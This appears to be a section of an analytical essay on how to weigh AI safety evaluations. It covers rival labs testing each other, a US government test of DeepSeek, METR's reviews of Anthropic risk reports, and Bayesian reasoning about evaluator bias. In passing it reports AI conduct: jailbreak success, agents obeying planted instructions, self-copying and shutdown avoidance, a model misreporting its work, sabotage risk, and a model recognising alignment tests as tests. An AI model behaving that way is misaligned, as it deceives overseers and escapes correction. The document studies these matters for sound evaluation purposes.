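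Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Anyone who distrusts METR will also want to know who would answer the question. The two sides would need to define more tightly what counts as a dangerous ability, since they could easily disagree about whether an incident like Mythos 5 publishing a malicious package was enough.

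The institute found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which is some evidence that misunderstanding didn't cause the stalemate. But a reader pointed out that the worried group began its own summary with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the worried group's position. It would have been useful for an arbiter to catch this omission.

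Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the results in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. Tetlock is a co-author, so an advocate of the method helped publish its disappointing result. In at least one newer experiment with the method, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help psychologists settle a dispute (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Using AI this way in a dispute about AI would require care, since a Claude model shouldn't arbitrate an argument about Claude. No evaluation of a particular AI system seems to have followed the full procedure yet.

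### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals can also evaluate each other's systems without designing the tests together. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time in August. Both companies relaxed some outside safeguards to make the testing possible. Each chose its own tests, so this was not an adversarial collaboration.

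Anthropic looked for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. It judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's own, flattered users to some degree.

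OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of whether a model invents facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models refused much less often but made more errors.

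Neither company looks obviously harsher. Both praised and criticised the other's models, and Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 went against its commercial interest. But the exercise can't show whether either was biased, because the companies ran different tests. OpenAI cautioned that its familiarity with its own models made a fair, exact comparison hard.

Rival companies could measure bias by grading the same transcripts. For example, each company could read the same 100 Claude transcripts and 100 GPT transcripts and count the deceptive ones.

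| Grader | Claude transcripts | GPT transcripts | GPT minus Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| OpenAI | 16 | 14 | −2 |

The two gaps differ by 12 points. General strictness can't explain this, because a grader who is strict with everyone raises both counts. But the 12 points don't show who is biased. If a neutral panel found a gap of 10, Anthropic would be right and OpenAI would be favouring itself. If the panel found −2, the reverse would be true. The same problem arises when comparing prosecution and defence experts without a neutral group.

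Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said that access for safety evaluations would continue, but a company that can cut off its evaluator has some power over that evaluator, even if it is a rival of similar size.

### A government testing a rival country's models

In the autumn of 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working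 on. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win. A White House plan issued that July had told the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so national policy partly determined what CAISI tested. Although such a test can measure a Chinese slant accurately, it can't detect an American one, which readers in Brazil or India might also want to know about.

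The security results are harder to dismiss. Cisco researchers had already reported in January 2025 that all 50 of their harmful prompts got past the safeguards of an earlier version of R1. But they also found that 96 percent got past those of Llama 3.1 405B, an American model from Meta. The size of the gap between the two countries' models therefore depends a good deal on which American models evaluators choose.

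The developer Eric Hartford replied to CAISI in a blog post called *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that the evaluation had found no backdoors or stolen data. He also argued that it blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's own service and running a downloaded copy of the model, which need not send anything to China. That difference matters to a hospital choosing how to use a model, but the finding about planted instructions applies to both uses, since a downloaded copy can follow those too. Hartford also has a commitment, as he is known for releasing versions of open models without their safety restrictions.

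Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's political summary went furthest beyond the evidence. He said the evaluation demonstrated that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but the only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese company. National loyalty may have had little effect on the measurements but strongly influenced the choice of questions and the final wording. A joint test with Chinese researchers would help with both, though neither government would easily agree to it.

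### Ways that opposition fails

Opponents may share an assumption that neither thinks to test. Both groups in the forecasting project put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at about 90 percent, so they had little reason to examine that figure in their debate. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied heavily on simulated situations, so a model that recognises simulations and behaves well in them could pass both companies' tests. The best protection is an evaluator who uses a different kind of evidence, such as records of how people use the system.

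Negotiation can also weaken a test. Suppose Ruth and Omar start with ten possible tests. Ruth rejects the three most likely to embarrass the developer, and Omar rejects the three most likely to clear it. The remaining four are the least likely to change anyone's mind. The consciousness project had a mild version of this problem. Its lenient criteria let a theory pass a prediction even if the results held for only some types of picture. The tests also concerned where in the brain consciousness arises, so supporters could revise the location and keep the theory's mathematical core. An arbiter can reduce the problem by letting each side choose one test that the other cannot veto, much as Kahneman and Hertwig each chose an experiment.

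Rivals who evaluate each other have a reason to be lenient, because each will later be evaluated by the other. Large American accounting firms used to review one another's work. Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review at about the time that Enron, an Andersen client, collapsed in an accounting scandal. This doesn't prove collusion, since reviewers can miss things. American lawmakers then created a public board to inspect the firms instead. AI developers also share an interest in avoiding strict regulation, so two of them might compete fiercely for customers and still prefer not to find that the whole industry's models are unsafe. Including an evaluator with no models to sell would make this mutual leniency harder to maintain.

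A hostile evaluator causes the opposite problem. Someone who produces 40 complaints about a rival's system looks more thorough than someone who produces ten, even if 30 of the 40 are false alarms. Readers can't tell hostility from diligence by counting complaints, but a planted-flaw test that includes sound systems can distinguish the two, and so can a rule that the accused side may answer each complaint in the same report. Clark recommends choosing an adversary carefully, and participants in past projects gave Isch and colleagues the same advice. A critic or a developer's employee who can't describe any result that would change their mind is a poor choice, however expert.

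This advice selects for people who were already fairly reasonable. Tetlock has long warned that adversarial collaboration is least feasible in the disputes that need it most. If the most committed people on each side refuse, a commissioner can recruit colleagues of theirs who share their views but have less reputation at stake, as Isch and colleagues suggest.

### Disputes that a joint test can settle

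Adversarial collaboration suits empirical questions whose answers could prove someone wrong. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026) advises against it when people mainly disagree about values or about what counts as evidence, unless they can identify a shared factual question. *Why They Disagree* similarly sorts arguments about AI risk into definitions, facts, causes and moral premises. Disputes about whether an AI system is trustworthy usually mix several of these.

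| Dispute | Can both sides accept a test? |
|---|---|
| How often does the assistant misreport its work? | Yes, once they agree on a grading rule and a sample |
| Does it misreport because it is confused? | Partly; they can vary how clear the evidence is and predict what it will do |
| Would the developer's monitoring catch sabotage? | Yes, for the kinds of sabotage they agree to plant |
| Does a false statement count as a lie without intent? | No; they can agree on a definition or report both counts |
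| Is a 3 percent error rate acceptable in a hospital? | No; the hospital has to decide, though a test can estimate the harm |
| Will the developer's future models stay under human control? | Not directly; they can only test earlier signs that both consider relevant |

The second row covers much of the argument about Mythos 5. Before Anthropic reran the model with clearer evidence, someone who thought it had made an honest mistake could have predicted that it would stop, and someone who thought it was dismissing evidence, that it would carry on. The result favoured the second view. The two sides could still disagree about how much blame the model deserves, but they would be arguing from the same facts.

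## Reading a finished verdict

A joint test helps only the people who can arrange one. Most readers of an AI evaluation had no say in who carried it out or how. They must decide how much to trust it from the published report, which is often just a page of conclusions.

### Five questions, in order

A sensible first question is who chose the evaluator, since that decision came before the others. Reports usually name whoever commissioned them but seldom mention evaluators the developer considered and rejected. If a report doesn't identify who chose the evaluator, it was probably the developer, as it was with Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators.

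The reader can then look for what the evaluators didn't know. A verdict is more believable if the graders didn't know the developer's name, and less believable if the evaluators never saw the training records. METR (2026), for example, based its pre-release observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on ordinary programming access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It refers readers to a later assessment for which it saw much more.

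Next, the reader should check what the evaluators fixed in advance. A missing plan matters less when the result is clear-cut. If the hospital's assistant misreports its work in 40 percent of tasks, it fails a 5 percent limit under any sensible grading rule. If the figure is 4 percent and nobody registered a plan, the reader should check whether the report gives enough detail to apply a different rule.

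How much text is redacted matters less than whether the conclusion depends on it. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether its conclusion depended on redacted text, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also matters whether the company being evaluated could edit the text. METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers can't tell which of the approved sentences METR would have written differently.

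Last, the reader should find out who disagreed and about what. Readers of Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" learned from METR how close the private estimate was. If nobody disagreed, the reader should ask whether anyone else saw enough of the evidence to disagree.

The answers help the reader estimate how often this evaluator, under these conditions, would clear a safe system and how often it would clear an unsafe one, though they don't add up to a score.

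### How far a verdict should move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how to use those two estimates. It starts from the odds that the reader gave before seeing the verdict:

odds of "safe" afterwards = odds before × (chance of this verdict if the system is safe ÷ chance of this verdict if it is unsafe)

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured such rates for AI evaluators. Suppose a friendly evaluator clears 95 percent of safe systems and 60 percent of unsafe ones, while a neutral evaluator clears 85 percent and 20 percent. A reader who thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe starts with odds of 1 that it is safe. If the friendly evaluator clears it, the odds become 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, so the probability that it is safe is 1.58/2.58, or 61 percent. If the neutral evaluator clears it, the odds become 0.85/0.20, or 4.25, and the probability is 81 percent.

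The same result is easier to see by imagining 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones.

| Verdict | Safe systems that get it | Unsafe systems that get it | Chance that a system with this verdict is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly evaluator clears the system | 95 | 60 | 61% |
| Neutral evaluator clears the system | 85 | 20 | 81% |
| Friendly evaluator fails the system | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| Neutral evaluator fails the system | 15 | 80 | 16% |

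An unfavourable verdict from the friendly evaluator is the strongest evidence in the table. That evaluator fails only five of the safe systems, so a system it fails is eight times as likely to be unsafe as safe. A reader who was 90 percent sure that the system was safe should drop to about 53 percent.

This holds only if friendliness makes the evaluator reluctant to fail safe systems. An evaluator who worries about looking soft might fail 20 of the 100 safe systems, which would lower the chance that a failed system is unsafe from 89 percent to 67 percent.

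For a hostile evaluator, the pattern reverses. If a campaigner clears 40 of the safe systems and only five of the unsafe ones, a cleared system has an 89 percent chance of being safe. A developer with a safe system can therefore gain a lot by letting its critics test it.

The calculation also shows why it matters who chose the evaluator, even when all evaluators are neutral. Suppose a developer can withhold an unfavourable report and hire someone else, up to three evaluators in all. If the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, at least one will clear a safe system 99.7 percent of the time and an unsafe one 48.8 percent of the time. A reader who sees only the favourable report should be about 67 percent confident that the system is safe, well below 81 percent.

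### When two evaluators agree

A second favourable verdict adds the most evidence when the second evaluator would make different mistakes from the first. Two neutral evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated would both clear about 72 of the 100 safe systems and four of the 100 unsafe ones, so a system that both clear is about 95 percent likely to be safe.

Two friendly evaluators with unrelated mistakes would both clear about 90 safe systems and 36 unsafe ones, so a system that both clear would have a 71 percent chance of being safe. But evaluators who share a loyalty probably share mistakes too. Suppose both have friends on the team that trained the system, and those friends give them the same reassuring explanation of the same awkward transcripts. Of the systems the first evaluator cleared, the second might then clear 93 of the 95 safe ones and 54 of the 60 unsafe ones. A system that both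 clear would then have a 63 percent chance (93/147) of being safe. The second verdict would add two percentage points, compared with ten if their mistakes were unrelated.

Evaluators who share evidence can make the same mistakes, just as evaluators who share friends can. Two neutral evaluators who both work only from a developer's risk report will miss whatever the developer left out.

Agreement between opponents is much stronger evidence. If the friendly evaluator and the campaigner both judge a system safe, and their mistakes are unrelated, it has a 93 percent chance of being safe. If three friendly evaluators with unrelated mistakes all judged it safe, the chance would be only 80 percent.

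### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good test of this way of reading, because METR has social ties to the company's staff. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in all five reviews below.

| Review | Verdict METR agreed with | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
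| METR, October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust |
| METR, March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 may have recognised some alignment tests as tests |
| METR, May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the verdict |
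| Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October 2026 | Low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, as of July | The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| METR, 5 November 2026 | Low risk from automated research with mid-July models | Those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's warning threshold |

In the May review, METR went through Anthropic's case claim by claim. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent, so people who put the chance at 1 percent or 45 percent would have ticked the same box.

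Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. (One of the five had never directly answered the question.) Ruth did much the same when she reread only the transcripts in her "deceptive" pile. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

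METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's verdict if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any key field of research. Anyone can check whether such reports exist, but only after a release, so reviewers deciding whether to release the model would not have had this evidence.

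METR's severity labels can mislead a hurried reader by making problems sound mild. In the May review, METR reserved "critical" for problems that would make it disagree with the report's main conclusion, which it had already accepted because of outside evidence. It marked several problems as "significant" and none as "critical". METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the problems critical if the answers had fallen short.

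By the October review, Anthropic had just raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the models' alignment. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about the risk from the next, more capable model, even if Anthropic trains and monitors it in the same way.

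They were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, so they might clear many unsafe systems. If they would clear 85 percent of safe systems and 70 percent of unsafe ones, then by Bayes' rule their agreement should move a reader from even odds to only 55 percent, a smaller shift than a clearance from the friendly evaluator would justify. A reader who thinks only about METR's friendships would miss that a weak test can make a neutral evaluator's verdict as uninformative as a biased one's.

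### What the reviews show about METR's independence

METR clearly doesn't just publish what Anthropic wants, since it criticised the company in its May and October reviews, which Anthropic could have vetoed. In May, it also recommended its original review over the softened version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that examples missing from the public version of the risk report had made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could have left that out without any reader noticing.

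A smaller bias in the overall verdict is still possible. Anthropic probably cares more about the conclusion that risk is low than about the quality of its survey questions, so an evaluator can criticize the reasoning severely without hurting the company much. An evaluator who wanted to protect both its reputation and its access might well write reviews like these, but an honest evaluator might too, if Anthropic's reports were poorly argued and the risk really was low.

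METR's use of outside evidence in May is similarly ambiguous. It found the report inadequate and could have stopped at "not established", but it drew on other evidence and ended up agreeing with the report's conclusion. A reviewer who is asked for an opinion about the risk should use everything it knows, and it would have been odd for METR to ignore its own test results. But people who like a conclusion tend to look harder for evidence to support it, and a reader can't tell from one review whether METR would have looked as hard for evidence against it.

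Five agreements in a row are weaker evidence that an evaluator is friendly than they seem. If all five systems were safe, then at the illustrative rates a friendly evaluator would clear all of them 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵) and a neutral one 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵). A reader who started at even odds should end up about 64 percent confident that the evaluator was friendly. For METR, the figure should be lower, because its reviews cover overlapping models from one company and so aren't five independent tests.

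### Is it a fallacy to consider an evaluator's ties?

The soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, so some people object that judging a report by its author's ties is an ad hominem fallacy. The objection holds for the report's arguments. An answer that covers everything from 0 to 50 percent can't show that a risk is very low, and METR's criticism of the survey would be just as good if everyone at METR owned shares in Anthropic or hated the company.

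But readers usually have to take part of a verdict on trust. When an evaluator says that evidence it can't publish supports a conclusion, the reader has only the evaluator's word and no argument to check. The evaluator's ties are relevant here for the same reason that a court wants to know who is paying an expert witness. Under Bayes' rule, the evaluator's error rates matter because the verdict stands in for evidence the reader hasn't seen. A reader who has seen all the evidence and can judge it learns nothing more from the verdict, so the evaluator's ties no longer matter.

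Cotra argues that evaluators should try to put readers in roughly that position. She writes that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators such as METR aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. She adds that publishing the evidence makes it harder for companies to get away with using "overly-friendly evaluators". Cotra works for METR and has an interest in its reputation for openness, but readers can assess this argument without relying on her word.

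Full openness isn't always possible. Anthropic says some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and it offers evaluators access instead of publishing it. METR's ties therefore matter a good deal in its November assessment, which has heavy redactions and ambiguous evidence, but hardly affect its criticism of the survey, which readers can follow for themselves. Even when an evaluator publishes everything it found, its ties may have influenced which tests it ran.

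Gyges argues, partly from METR's ties, that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That isn't a fallacy, because the ties could affect what METR would do if it found something serious, but citing the essay as proof that METR's verdicts are wrong would be one.

### Dismissing unwelcome verdicts

Readers have loyalties too. Someone convinced that AI is dangerous may look up an evaluator's friends and funders only when a verdict is reassuring, and an AI enthusiast may do so only when it is alarming. Each will find real ties but still end up with a distorted picture, because they checked only the verdicts they disliked.

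A reader can guard against the effect of an evaluator's loyalties by estimating, before looking at the conclusion, how often that evaluator would approve a safe system and how often it would approve an unsafe one. Those estimates determine how much weight each possible verdict deserves. A friendly evaluator's criticism deserves more weight than its praise, so discounting both equally would be a mistake.

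A friendly evaluator's clearance is still some evidence that a system is safe. It raised the reader's confidence from 50 to 61 percent. A clearance should lower confidence only if the evaluator clears unsafe systems more often than safe ones, which friendship alone would not explain.

Suspicion is hardest to test when it can explain any result. If METR agrees with Anthropic, a critic can call it captured, and if METR criticises Anthropic, the critic can say it is trying to gain credibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Dario Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse, and pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Amodei has an obvious interest in making that point, but he is right that a motive that fits every action is no evidence of bias. A critic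 needs a pattern that a fair evaluator would not produce, such as METR rating the same weakness more gently in an Anthropic report than in one from a company where METR's staff know nobody.
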